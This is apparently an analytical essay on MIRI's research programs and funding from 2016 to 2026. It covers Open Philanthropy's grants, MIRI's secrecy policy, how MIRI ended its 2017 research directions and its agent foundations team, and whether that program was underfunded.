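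The review also did more to answer doubts about MIRI's technical ability than doubts about the relevance of its research. Dewey had said that using the theory to explain or improve a real AI system was the kind of evidence most likely to make him more optimistic about applying it, but nobody had done this with logical induction.

A larger grant was therefore defensible, but three years was a long commitment on this evidence. Open Philanthropy had planned an in-depth reassessment for 2018 and had now promised money beyond that date. A one-year grant of $1.25 million would have supported the same work while leaving later funding undecided.

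### Grants set by a committee

Open Philanthropy's next two grants were each larger per year than the one before. Its record of the 2019 grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, lists $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. Open Philanthropy gave another $7,703,750 in 2020.

| Year | Amount | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.5 million |
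| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33 million |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85 million |

Open Philanthropy also gave $150,000 for a program that retrained people to work on AI safety. Some of the grants overlapped, and MIRI (2020) calculated that it would receive $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and 2021, roughly 60% of its expected budget. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and Open Philanthropy partner.

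Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of the basic arguments for and against both later grants had changed little. A committee of staff and outside advisors set the amounts. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the members read material from several organizations, discussed it, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget, and Open Philanthropy averaged their votes. It admitted to providing less oversight than it would have liked, and said that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these organizations.

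Averaging the committee members' votes protects unpopular long shots, since one enthusiastic member can keep a program funded, but it also makes a program hard to end. If four of five members vote for $0 and the fifth votes for $5 million, the program still gets $1 million, and nobody has to explain what would make the committee stop funding it.

Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in February 2020. MIRI's leaders had come to doubt their research by that year, though their doubts may have grown after the grant. Nothing in Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant suggests that the committee knew about these doubts.

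### Research that outsiders could not read

By then, outsiders could see much less of MIRI's work. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018), MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them, usually because it expected a safety benefit.

One reason was that research on alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares gave the example of interval arithmetic, a method of keeping track of rounding errors, which makes calculations more trustworthy without making them faster. He contrasted it with probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. He thought MIRI could not easily tell in advance which kind of discovery its work would lead to.

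Soares also expected secrecy to speed up the research. MIRI's researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they did not have to worry about the consequences of sharing an idea. Secrecy would also save them the time spent explaining unfinished work. He compared MIRI's results to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose ideas about electromagnetism became much more useful to others once James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

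He acknowledged that secrecy would reduce the scientific feedback MIRI received, make it harder to recruit researchers, and make it harder for donors to know whether its work deserved support. He considered the policy workable partly because money had become less scarce, so the 2017 grant may have made it easier for MIRI to keep its research secret.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the experiment would at least provide data on what such a policy does. One early effect was that Buck Shlegeris could not answer many questions about his technical work, as he warned when he invited questions from the public in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*.

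Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI until it closed the team, came to doubt that secrecy sped up research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), he wrote that secret research lacks the feedback public research gets, and that he thought this slowed it down significantly. Some people at MIRI disagreed. Demski also recalled an assumption that something would happen if the team found a good enough result, though he was unclear what. His view is one researcher's impression, but Soares's prediction of faster progress also rested on researchers' reports about their own thinking, and nobody outside MIRI could compare the two.

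Even people who know a program well may not speak openly about it. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher MIRI had supported, later criticized it for paying too little attention to existing research in fields such as learning theory. She said she had mostly felt uncomfortable raising such criticisms while MIRI was paying her, although it had never pressured her to keep quiet. She still considered the broad goals of agent foundations essential to alignment.

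Her criticism resembles one from the 2016 review, in which an academic said a MIRI paper could have used an existing learning theory framework instead of reinventing it. Soares replied that the differences mattered for MIRI's purposes. A funder trying to settle that disagreement would have learned a lot from a confidential conversation with Kosoy, whose draft was among the papers under review.

### What another funder could copy

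Much of the 2016 process is worth copying. Open Philanthropy asked for predictions before it saw the reviews, separated technical quality from relevance, and published its reasons and several of the reviews. Another funder could improve on this process by summarizing the team's case and asking the team to correct the summary before any reviewer begins. Dewey's summary exposed the misunderstandings only after he and Soares had spent many hours on them.

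A funder should also let the team choose at least one result it considers its best, and ask reviewers to judge related papers together. Before contacting experts, the funder should decide how many to consult and roughly how the grant would change if none, one or most of them were enthusiastic. Otherwise it may keep looking until it finds someone who agrees.

If the research is secret, the funder could require, as a condition of the grant, that two or three independent experts read the private results each year. They would sign confidentiality agreements and report only whether the work had advanced, how good it was, and whether it still seemed relevant. Letting a few more people see ideas that might be dangerous would add only a little risk if the team already shares them with a dozen employees.

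If the team refuses, the funder can still support it, but should lower its estimate of p each year, as it would for a program with no results. The funder should not increase the grant merely because the team says its private work is going well. In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected MIRI's new research to die soon, but donors could not check whether that confidence was justified.

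## How MIRI ended its research programs, 2017 to 2024

In December 2020, two years after Soares wrote hopefully about MIRI's 2017 research directions, MIRI announced that they had largely failed. The announcement did not cover agent foundations, MIRI's main focus from 2013, which continued there for another three and a half years. The two endings are easy to confuse, partly because MIRI has merged them in later summaries. In December 2024, for example, MIRI wrote that it had begun to scale back its "alignment research program" in late 2020 and 2021.

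| Date | Program | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Agent foundations | Becomes MIRI's main focus |
| 2017 | 2017 research directions | MIRI starts the program and keeps most of it private |
| December 2019 | 2017 research directions | Soares reports steady progress but disappointing results |
| December 2020 | 2017 research directions | Soares says the project has largely failed |
| 2021–2022 | Both | MIRI looks for better plans, supports both programs on a smaller scale, and keeps the agent foundations team at the same size |
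| 2023 | Both | MIRI turns to policy and communications, which it announces in January 2024 |
| End of June 2024 | Agent foundations | The team leaves MIRI |

### What MIRI started in 2017

The second program began because MIRI's senior staff had come to expect artificial general intelligence sooner. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), shorter timelines changed which research was likely to produce useful results in time. MIRI therefore began some exploratory work, which it planned to keep private at least through late 2017.

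Agent foundations researchers mostly prove theorems and refine definitions. In the new program, as Soares described it in 2018, researchers also wrote software to test their intuitions. They hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train today's AI models. Systems built on the new foundations were meant to be easier to understand and align from the start, though Soares did not expect them to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed or efficiency. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had started a forerunner of the program about three years earlier.

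The new program could also take on more people. Mathematicians suited to agent foundations were rare, but Soares believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the new work. In late 2017, MIRI raised $2.5 million from 358 donors to explore the new directions while continuing agent foundations (MIRI 2017). Its annual spending grew from a planned $2.25 million in 2017 to about $6 million in 2019.

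The programs still shared a purpose that MIRI called deconfusion, which meant replacing muddled ideas about things like optimization with ideas clear enough to reason with. Soares thought that anyone unexcited by logical induction would probably be unexcited by the new work too. He also came across a solution to one of the original agent foundations problems while working on the new directions.

### From steady progress to failure

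In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress on the new directions steady and significant but much slower than it wanted, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. A year later, Soares said he felt a little less confused every week. One example was discovering that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. But he had expected exciting results by then and was disappointed to have spent so much time improving his frameworks instead. He still expected such results "reasonably soon", and MIRI (2019) planned to add around ten people to a research team that was about to reach 20.

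By December 2020 Soares had changed his mind. In a statement published by MIRI (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He could not tell which of three causes was responsible:

- MIRI had carried out the work badly.
- The problem was inherently hard.
- The underlying theory was flawed.

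As with any stalled program, the right next step depends on why this one failed, and so do the implications for agent foundations. If the two programs shared flawed assumptions, the failure would count against both, but if the cause was poor software engineering, it would be almost no evidence about the theorems. Outsiders could not help identify the cause because the work was private.

Soares could decide to stop without knowing the cause. He wrote that the work was moving too slowly given how soon advanced AI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed, and that a project that is too slow should give way to one with a real chance of affecting the first such systems. He said he still had some hope for the theory itself.

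The speed of the reversal is harder to explain. Suppose Soares had given the project a 30% chance of success in December 2019 and a 5% chance a year later. A year without exciting results would justify that drop only if a workable project had about an 88% chance of producing them that year. But in 2019 he had written that years often pass between sizable results in this kind of research, so the lack of results in 2020 was probably only part of the reason. He may also have built up doubts since 2017, come to expect an earlier deadline, or seen discouraging results that MIRI never published.

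A change in working conditions may have contributed too. During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers lived and worked together in rural areas. MIRI reported that this shortened their feedback cycles and led to more changes of direction, the biggest of which was the move away from the 2017 program.

MIRI closed the program gradually. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others turned to new experiments. The leadership considered hosting a more varied set of projects, committing to an entirely new approach, or carrying some of the old theory into a different plan. It favored none of these and remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals from other groups. In the stopping model, the 2020 decision came from a fall in the value of continuing, since the only alternative MIRI could name was to search for a better plan.

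### Agent foundations after 2020

Agent foundations was still producing new work when Soares made his statement. MIRI's favorite public results of 2020 included Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as dependent on how one divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, models reasoning by someone whose hypotheses may not include the truth. Both address the difficulty that Emmy, the agent inside her own world, was meant to illustrate.

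In 2021 and 2022 MIRI's leaders mostly searched for new plans, talked with other people working on AI risk, and wrote up their background views. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. MIRI's total spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

Keeping the team was consistent with what MIRI had said about the 2017 program. If that program had failed because of poor execution or a flaw specific to it, agent foundations might still work. But the deadline argument applied at least as strongly to agent foundations, which had more steps to complete before developers could use it. The leadership eventually reached that conclusion but did not act on it until 2024.

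### Why MIRI turned to policy

MIRI said it put policy and communications ahead of research because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hopeful that governments would act.

MIRI lost hope in the whole field. It thought that researchers everywhere, including its own, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that most of them were working on side issues or assuming the central difficulties away. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. Those staff concluded that developers might need few or no new ideas to build an AI capable of destroying the world. This was evidence that less time remained, but not that MIRI's theorems were wrong or that its researchers had become less able.

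The new hope came from the public response to Yudkowsky and others in 2023. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that his article in *TIME* was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing. The chief executives of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader began by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

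These events raised c, the value of what MIRI's people could do instead of research. They show that officials were willing to listen, but not that governments would agree to stop AI development. MIRI called its policy efforts very unlikely to succeed and said that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to.

| Stated reason | Date | What it concerned | Main effect in the stopping model |
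|---|---|---|---|
| Work too slow for the deadline | 2020 | The 2017 research directions | Lowers the value of continuing |
| Little progress by anyone on the central difficulties | 2023 | All alignment research | Lowers the value of continuing |
| AI models better than expected | 2023 | All alignment research | Brings the deadline closer |
| Public and policymakers more receptive than expected | 2023 | The alternative | Raises the opportunity cost |
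| Significant results unlikely in time | 2024 | Agent foundations | Lowers the value of continuing |

MIRI's policy goal also partly weakens the deadline argument. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, which would give theorists more time. In the earlier example, a workable two-stage program had a 19% chance of finishing within four years. A 10% chance of a halt that added ten years would raise the program's overall chance to 25%. MIRI recognized this connection when it said that technical work might not have time to succeed unless policy provided more.

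Soares and Yudkowsky saw another obstacle besides time. According to a footnote in the January 2024 update, both believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at humanity's present level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first and then leave alignment to the smarter people. That view gives little reason to keep today's mathematicians on the problem, even if a halt seems likely.

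### Thiergart's dissent

Lisa Thiergart objected because she wanted MIRI to remain a research organization, but with a different focus from agent foundations. She wanted its researchers to run more experiments and help develop safety standards that regulators could measure. They could use their experience in agent foundations to build theoretical frameworks for that purpose.

Thiergart also disagreed about the audience for MIRI's arguments, which MIRI planned to make to the public in broad, often philosophical terms. She thought that technical arguments aimed at government science advisors, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies were scarcer, and that MIRI might be unusually able to supply them. She expected that influencing AI companies and building a stronger consensus among researchers would achieve more in the next one to three years than hoping for major regulation.

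Her proposal would have redirected the research by making the theory of agency a tool for writing standards. This would probably have served the policy goal well. The proposal therefore gave the agent foundations team a possible role at MIRI, but little reason to continue its existing program.

### The team's departure

In its January 2024 update, MIRI said it would continue its alignment research programs and expand its research team. Within six months, it announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June and its members would continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that AI had advanced rapidly and that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about its work producing significant results in time.

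The leadership considered at least two ways to keep the team connected to MIRI. It could have given the team a new focus, perhaps one similar to Thiergart's proposal. Or the team could have become independent under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, with MIRI receiving and administering donations made specifically for the team, as it did for the research group AI Impacts.

MIRI said that parting ways "made the most sense" but didn't explain what was wrong with either option. Fiscal sponsorship would have cost it little money, so the opportunity cost of the researchers' time can't fully explain the decision. MIRI may have wanted to spare its managers the extra work, or the team may have preferred an organization that believed in its research.

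Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, put the emphasis somewhat differently. He said that the leadership as a whole did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although he thought it was good that the research existed. He also said that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. On his account, the team left because of the leadership's judgment about its program, and MIRI's turn to policy did not by itself rule out technical work.

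### No condition set in advance

MIRI came closest to a stopping rule in 2017, when it promised to reassess in the fall how much work to put into the exploratory program. It gave a date but did not say what would lead it to expand or end the work. In 2018 Soares wrote that people at MIRI had models of which short-term feats would indicate progress. That would have been a good basis for a rule, but he did not list the feats. By the end of 2019 the date had become "reasonably soon," which could mean six months or three years.

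Soares made dated predictions of how much progress MIRI would make in each area of agent foundations, and he and Garrabrant later graded the results from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). The grades below come from MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), with the predictions in parentheses.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and reasoning about the physical world | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) |
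| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) |
| Reasoning about smarter agents | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| Tolerating errors | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 2 (1) |
| Specifying values | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 (1) |

This grading was unusually open, but MIRI did best in the area that produced logical induction and worst in the two areas closest to what an AI developer would need, which were making AI systems tolerate their designers' mistakes and telling them what to value. MIRI also attached no consequences to the grades. It could have decided, for instance, that two years of 1s in an area would lead it to restate the problem.

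In 2018 MIRI also combined most of the last three areas in the table into one category. Each grade reflected the year's most important result, so the new category scored 3, 4 and 4, and the 1s and 2s disappeared from the main list. MIRI published the old grades as well and warned that the new ones made its 2016 predictions look too accurate. But a funder who reads only a program's summary can easily miss this kind of change.

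The grades excluded research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon, so they could not track most of the 2017 program. Soon after becoming executive director, Soares (answering questions as So8res) had called progress on the core problems "a very fuzzy metric" and said that MIRI therefore also counted papers, forum posts, conferences and workshop participants. Those counts are easier to check but mostly measure activity.

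MIRI could have set a usable rule even for private research. In 2018 it could have committed to shrink the new program unless, by the end of 2020, software built on the program's foundations had learned a small task chosen in advance. Two outside experts who had signed confidentiality agreements could have judged whether they understood how the software did it. A failure would not have shown which of Soares's three causes was responsible, but the experts might have been able to say which was most likely.

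### Who decided

Soares and Yudkowsky helped invent the 2017 program. By Soares's account, it stopped being a main project when they both lost hope in it. In 2024, "senior leadership" made the decision about agent foundations, again largely because of their pessimism. MIRI mentioned no outside review in either case and did not say whether the agent foundations researchers agreed with the assessment of their work.

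The founders stopped one of their own projects within a year of planning to enlarge it, and said publicly that it had failed. This is some evidence that sunk costs did not make them defend their projects for too long, which is the usual worry about founders. But a program that depends on two people's hope is also vulnerable to changes in their mood or general outlook. By late 2021 Yudkowsky was describing humanity's whole situation as "incredibly grim", and pessimism that broad is little help in deciding which research is better than the rest. An outside judge could have helped to assess the prospects of agent foundations separately from those of everything else.

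MIRI did not make either decision because it was short of money. In 2020 it received about $6.4 million, mostly from Open Philanthropy, and chose not to hold a fundraiser that winter. At the end of 2024, six months after the agent foundations team left, it expected to have $16 million, enough for just over two years.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could read and judge the main results in agent foundations, as Open Philanthropy's reviewers had done. For the 2017 program, they had only MIRI's word, first that the work was making steady progress and later that it had failed. The report of failure is more credible, because MIRI had little to gain from inventing it. But it gives other researchers almost no help in avoiding the same mistakes, since they don't know what MIRI tried.

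Donors also had few occasions to ask questions. MIRI held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025, so for six years it did not have to present a full case for its plans to the public. Its newsletter stopped in July 2022 and, according to MIRI (2024), returned only after the turn to policy was complete. MIRI published long essays and discussions in 2021 and 2022, and a careful reader could have seen its leaders becoming more pessimistic. But those essays were mostly about why alignment was hard, and a donor would not have learned from them how the agent foundations team was doing or what might lead MIRI to let the team go.

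### MIRI's work since then

By late 2026 MIRI was working mainly to persuade governments and the public to support a global halt to the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, drafts terms that would stop dangerous advances but leave today's safe applications available. MIRI also publishes memos for policymakers and runs AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis. The new strategy has attracted money. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it raised $3.4 million toward a $6 million goal, then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had long been Open Philanthropy's partner.

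## Whether MIRI's agent-foundations program failed or was underfunded

People who say that MIRI's agent-foundations program failed usually mean that it gave AI developers nothing they could use, while those who say it was underfunded usually mean that a handful of mathematicians did good work on a small budget. Both could be true, because the program may have produced good research without advancing alignment. A larger budget may or may not have changed that. Even if it would have, MIRI could have been right to end the program if the same people or money could do more good elsewhere.

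### Results and aims

MIRI (2016) described what it hoped would happen if alignment went well. In the short term, a research community would work out in principle what the problems were and build formal tools for tackling them. It would then get a clearer picture of smarter-than-human AI. In the long term, researchers would solve a weak version of the alignment problem for limited AI systems that were just capable enough to help prevent AI accidents and misuse.

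The program did best at building formal tools. Logical induction even helped with a problem it was not designed for: how a system can trust a successor that reasons in the same way. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), there had been no major advance on that problem since 2012, and MIRI had planned to give it less attention. Then logical induction solved several open versions of it. This is some evidence that this problem and the one logical induction was designed for have a common core, as they should if a compact theory of agency exists.

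Another tool, reflective oracles, lets agents reason about equally powerful agents without running into paradoxes. Malo Bourgon reported in *2015 in review* (2016) that Jan Leike had used it to solve a longstanding open problem in game theory.

Embedded Agency contributed to understanding the problems. It presented four research areas as parts of one unsolved problem, how to define good reasoning and decision-making for an agent that is part of its environment. That made the field easier to explain and enter, but the paper mostly reorganized open questions.

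Infra-Bayesianism comes closer to answering one of them, since it describes how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is exactly true. Kosoy had already worked on a related problem in a paper on forecasting with incomplete models. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) noted that the paper adapted methods from logical induction to predict sequences unrelated to logic. Infra-Bayesianism is still a theory of idealized learners, several steps away from a method for trained systems.

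The program did much worse on the problems closest to its long-term aim. One was corrigibility, which means building a system that lets its operators correct it. After a disappointing 2015, Malo Bourgon suggested that corrigibility might be less tractable than MIRI had thought, or that researchers might first need better theory in areas such as logical uncertainty. Logical induction supplied some of that theory in 2016, yet MIRI rated its progress on tolerating errors as limited that year, as it had in 2015. This favors the explanation that corrigibility was less tractable, though the evidence is inconclusive because researchers had spent less time on the problem than they planned. MIRI also launched a separate machine learning agenda in 2016, partly to work on such problems. It found that agenda less obviously tractable than its other work, and the researchers moved on in 2017.

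Public progress then slowed. Scott Garrabrant had predicted that MIRI's 2018 grades across five categories would total 12. They totaled 8, and none was higher than 2 out of 5. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) warned that these grades were a poor guide to overall progress, because MIRI had kept more research private than Garrabrant expected.

### Influence on alignment

In late 2025 a reader of MIRI's fundraising appeal asked which of MIRI's projects had been major successes, and how MIRI could tell. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", and said it had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also called a separate research push "absolutely the right bet", although it resulted in essentially nothing. This was probably the program that began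 in 2017, though the employee dated it to 2020 and 2021.

Influencing discussions is an achievement, but it falls far short of making an AI system safer. The best example of useful influence may be a paper on learned optimization that Evan Hubinger, then a MIRI research intern, wrote with Garrabrant and three others. It considers what happens if training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, with a goal that differs from the one its developers trained it for. This question grew out of one of the four areas in Embedded Agency, and it applies to the kind of systems developers build. Developers still need a way to prevent the danger the paper describes.

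Some sceptics know the field well. One early contributor worked on a result about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but the pair does best by cooperating. It showed that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate safely in a single round. In 2026 this contributor wrote that agent foundations has little connection to aligning the AI systems now in development, and is "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. The contributor still loves the work, so this judgment is hard to dismiss as hostility or ignorance.

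Another sceptic argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, so any such theory would need wildly unrealistic assumptions. Richard Ngo, an agent foundations researcher, replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. He added that it is hard to tell whether a subject is really messy or only seems so because nobody understands it. This is a good reason not to rule out a compact theory, but it does little to show that one is likely, and Ngo accepted that some fields have never found one.

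The program therefore succeeded as mathematics and gave alignment researchers some useful concepts, but it did not produce a method that developers could apply.

### Income, spending and staff

The income, spending and net assets in the table come from MIRI's tax filings, as compiled in Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The number of researchers comes from MIRI's own reports and covers all its research programs. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and a dash marks a missing figure.

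| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year's end | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.72 | 0.70 | 1.8 | – |
| 2014 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 2015 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 2016 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 3.1 | 7 |
| 2017 | 5.94 | 2.12 | 7.6 | at least 5 hired, some left |
| 2018 | 5.71 | 3.66 | 8.9 | 3 hired |
| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.6 | almost 20 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.6 | – |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.6 | – |
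| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.8 | – |
| 2023 | – | 5.4 to 7.7 | – | – |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.2 | – |

MIRI's own reviews count money slightly differently. The range for 2023 is MIRI's range for its yearly expenses from 2019 to 2023. Its cash and investments fell from $23.6 million to $19.6 million during 2023, according to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024). MIRI had 26 employees in 2018 and, according to Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, 32 at the end of 2022, including non-researchers in both years.

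MIRI said it did not need formal fundraisers between 2019 and the end of 2024 because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its research ambitions.

"Underfunded" can mean that a program could not afford people it wanted to hire, or that another dollar would have done more good there than elsewhere. A critic of agent foundations could agree that MIRI was short of money in 2016 and still think donors were right not to give it more.

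### Before 2017

In November 2016, MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* reported that MIRI had missed its $750,000 target by about $160,000 and could not afford to give all its promising candidates a three-month trial. MIRI estimated that each additional $75,000 a year would pay for one more trial over the next 18 months, up to three to five trials, so funding all of them would have taken at most $375,000 a year. Donors made up the $160,000 by late December, but MIRI said that money still limited how many people it could try out.

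One donor gave to MIRI that winter without fully endorsing its research, because other safety groups were short of people while MIRI was short of money. The donor guessed, with little confidence, that this difference made MIRI 5 to 20 times better as a place to donate. Open Philanthropy had recently considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year and decided against it.

Money was not the only limit, though. MIRI had doubled its research team in 2015 and deliberately slowed its growth in 2016 to integrate the new staff. It also won a $75,000 grant for a corrigibility project with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, but had to cancel the project because it could not fill the postdoctoral position in time. It ended 2016 with net assets of $3.1 million, more than it planned to spend in 2017. It could have paid for every trial from its reserves, though it would then have had less to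 fall back on if it hired the candidates permanently.

The program was underfunded in this period in the sense that it had too little money to try all its promising candidates. The shortage was modest and ended within about a year.

### From 2017 to 2023

In 2017 MIRI raised more than two and a half times as much as in 2016, and cryptocurrency made up about 42% of the donations. In 2018 it had more money than it expected and found more ways to spend it, including internships, recruitment workshops, higher salaries and about $300,000 for a new office.

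MIRI's own earlier goal is a useful standard for whether this was enough. In 2016 it said it wanted to grow to 13–17 technical researchers on a budget of $3–4 million, and would then probably stop growing. Its spending reached that range in 2018, and its research team passed that size in 2019. MIRI spent $6.05 million in 2019, compared with the $3.5 million it had projected at the end of 2017.

However, much of the growth went to the 2017 research directions, which could use engineers. MIRI explained that it had previously hired only people whose research taste very closely matched its own, and that it could relax this requirement for the new work. Agent foundations may therefore have stayed small even as MIRI as a whole became well funded.

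By the end of 2021 MIRI had $29.6 million, enough for more than four years at that year's rate of spending, but it did not try to expand the agent foundations team in 2021 or 2022. If the team was underfunded in those years, MIRI's leaders were mostly responsible, because they chose not to spend the money on it.

The best argument that the program was underfunded rests on the timing of donations. MIRI took in $6.9 million from 2013 to 2016, when its leaders believed in agent foundations, and $25.6 million in 2021, when they had lost much of their hope. Some of the 2021 money might have accomplished more if it had come six years earlier.

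### What more money could have bought

In 2016 MIRI spent about $250,000 per researcher per year, including overhead. If agent foundations had five researchers on average from 2013 to mid-2024, they did about 55 researcher-years of work. Doubling that effort would have cost roughly $14 million at 2016 prices.

The earlier example, a problem of unknown difficulty with a 20% chance of being solvable, gives a rough idea of what doubling the program might have achieved. On the same assumptions, 55 researcher-years have a 5.2% chance of solving the problem and 110 have a 6.7% chance. Since the larger program would still have failed more than nine times in ten, the smaller one's failure is almost no evidence that money was the obstacle.

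A gain of 1.5 percentage points would still justify the effort if success were worth more than about 2,300 researcher-years of established safety work, assuming each additional researcher could otherwise have produced five-eighths of a unit a year, as in the example with a team of eight. The calculation also assumes that the additional researchers would have been as able as the first ones and would not have repeated their mistakes. Supporters and critics of agent foundations may disagree more about the value of success than about anything in MIRI's accounts.

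### The field after 2024

The claim that agent foundations is underfunded became more plausible when MIRI parted with its team. The researchers lost a stable employer, and Abram Demski was already looking for funding when he announced his departure. In 2016, a member of MIRI's board had argued that researchers in a field without agreed foundations do best with secure funding that does not depend on one institution, because nobody can reliably judge which work is useful. She thought such security might make the typical researcher less productive but the rare successes more valuable. Researchers who rely on a series of short grants do not depend on one institution, but they lack that security.

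A field's difficulty in raising money doesn't show that it deserves more. A funder could test whether agent foundations is underfunded by inviting applications for a modest fund and comparing the best proposals it could not afford with the weakest safety projects it already supports. The field would be underfunded if the rejected proposals were better, and short of researchers if only two or three serious applicants came forward.

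The answer also depends on what counts as agent foundations. One defender of the field agreed with MIRI's leaders that the research they had funded was unlikely to yield much, but saw promise in other work, including singular learning theory (a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn) and natural abstractions (the idea that different minds will tend to form the same concepts). These projects began from different assumptions, so MIRI's experience is weaker evidence about them.

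### Too few people with too similar ideas

A reply to MIRI's 2024 strategy update counted only 10 to 20 original attempts at alignment and attributed the lack of progress partly to their similarity. MIRI's hiring supports this explanation. MIRI insisted on a very close match in research taste, which tends to select people who share its assumptions, and more money would only have let it hire more of them.

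Lack of interest was not the main constraint on the field. MIRI's 2018 summer program, which was more mathematical than the previous year's, had more than 170 applicants for 30 places, up from 50 for 20 the year before. Many were probably beginners, but anyone seeking variety had people to choose from.

A funder could test this explanation by supporting several small groups that work on the same problem from different starting assumptions. If some get much further than MIRI did, MIRI's progress was probably limited by its narrow range of ideas. If they all stall at the same step, the problem itself is more likely to be hard.

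### Poor organization and neglected theory

Kosoy thinks MIRI made important progress but missed an opportunity to do much more. She blames its neglect of existing research in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory, along with an echo chamber, too much influence from the founders and poor organization. Her own approach relies on learning theory, so she might be expected to think MIRI should have used more of it, but she also saw MIRI's work up close.

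Other evidence suggests that MIRI was bad at passing on what it knew. A participant in one of its workshops on decision theory promised to write up an idea, but later found it easy to explain at a party and impossible to put on paper. The participant thought that much of MIRI's knowledge was folklore of this kind. Even the donor who gave in late 2016 thought MIRI's researchers were not very good at explaining their work. Yet Soares considered the time spent drafting papers one of MIRI's main mistakes of 2016, and MIRI planned to spend less time on papers in 2017.

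If Kosoy is right, specialists in learning theory or control theory should be able to find existing theorems that answer questions MIRI treated as open. Her own research is also a test: if it gets further than MIRI's did with comparable resources, that would be evidence against MIRI's methods and in favor of the broader field. If it stalls too, poor organization at MIRI was probably not the main obstacle.

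### A funder with other priorities

Ngo put much of the blame on Open Philanthropy in a 2026 retrospective on the alignment field. He compared its 2017 AI safety grants, which included $3.75 million for MIRI, almost $10 million for university groups and $30 million for OpenAI. In his view, Open Philanthropy was following conventional prestige. MIRI had understood the danger of advanced AI before almost anyone else, so a funder that believed in long shots should have given it more than it could use. Instead, MIRI became a small part of the field it had founded.

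Ngo acknowledged that he now works in agent foundations and that he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety. His argument is good evidence that MIRI's judgment deserved attention. But foreseeing a danger and knowing how to prevent it are different skills, and Open Philanthropy's reviewers had doubted whether the mathematics would help.

Wei Dai, who helped develop the decision theory that MIRI later built on, objected that Ngo had left out MIRI's own strategic mistakes. Around 2013 MIRI had planned to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. According to Dai, a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for an attempt at this.

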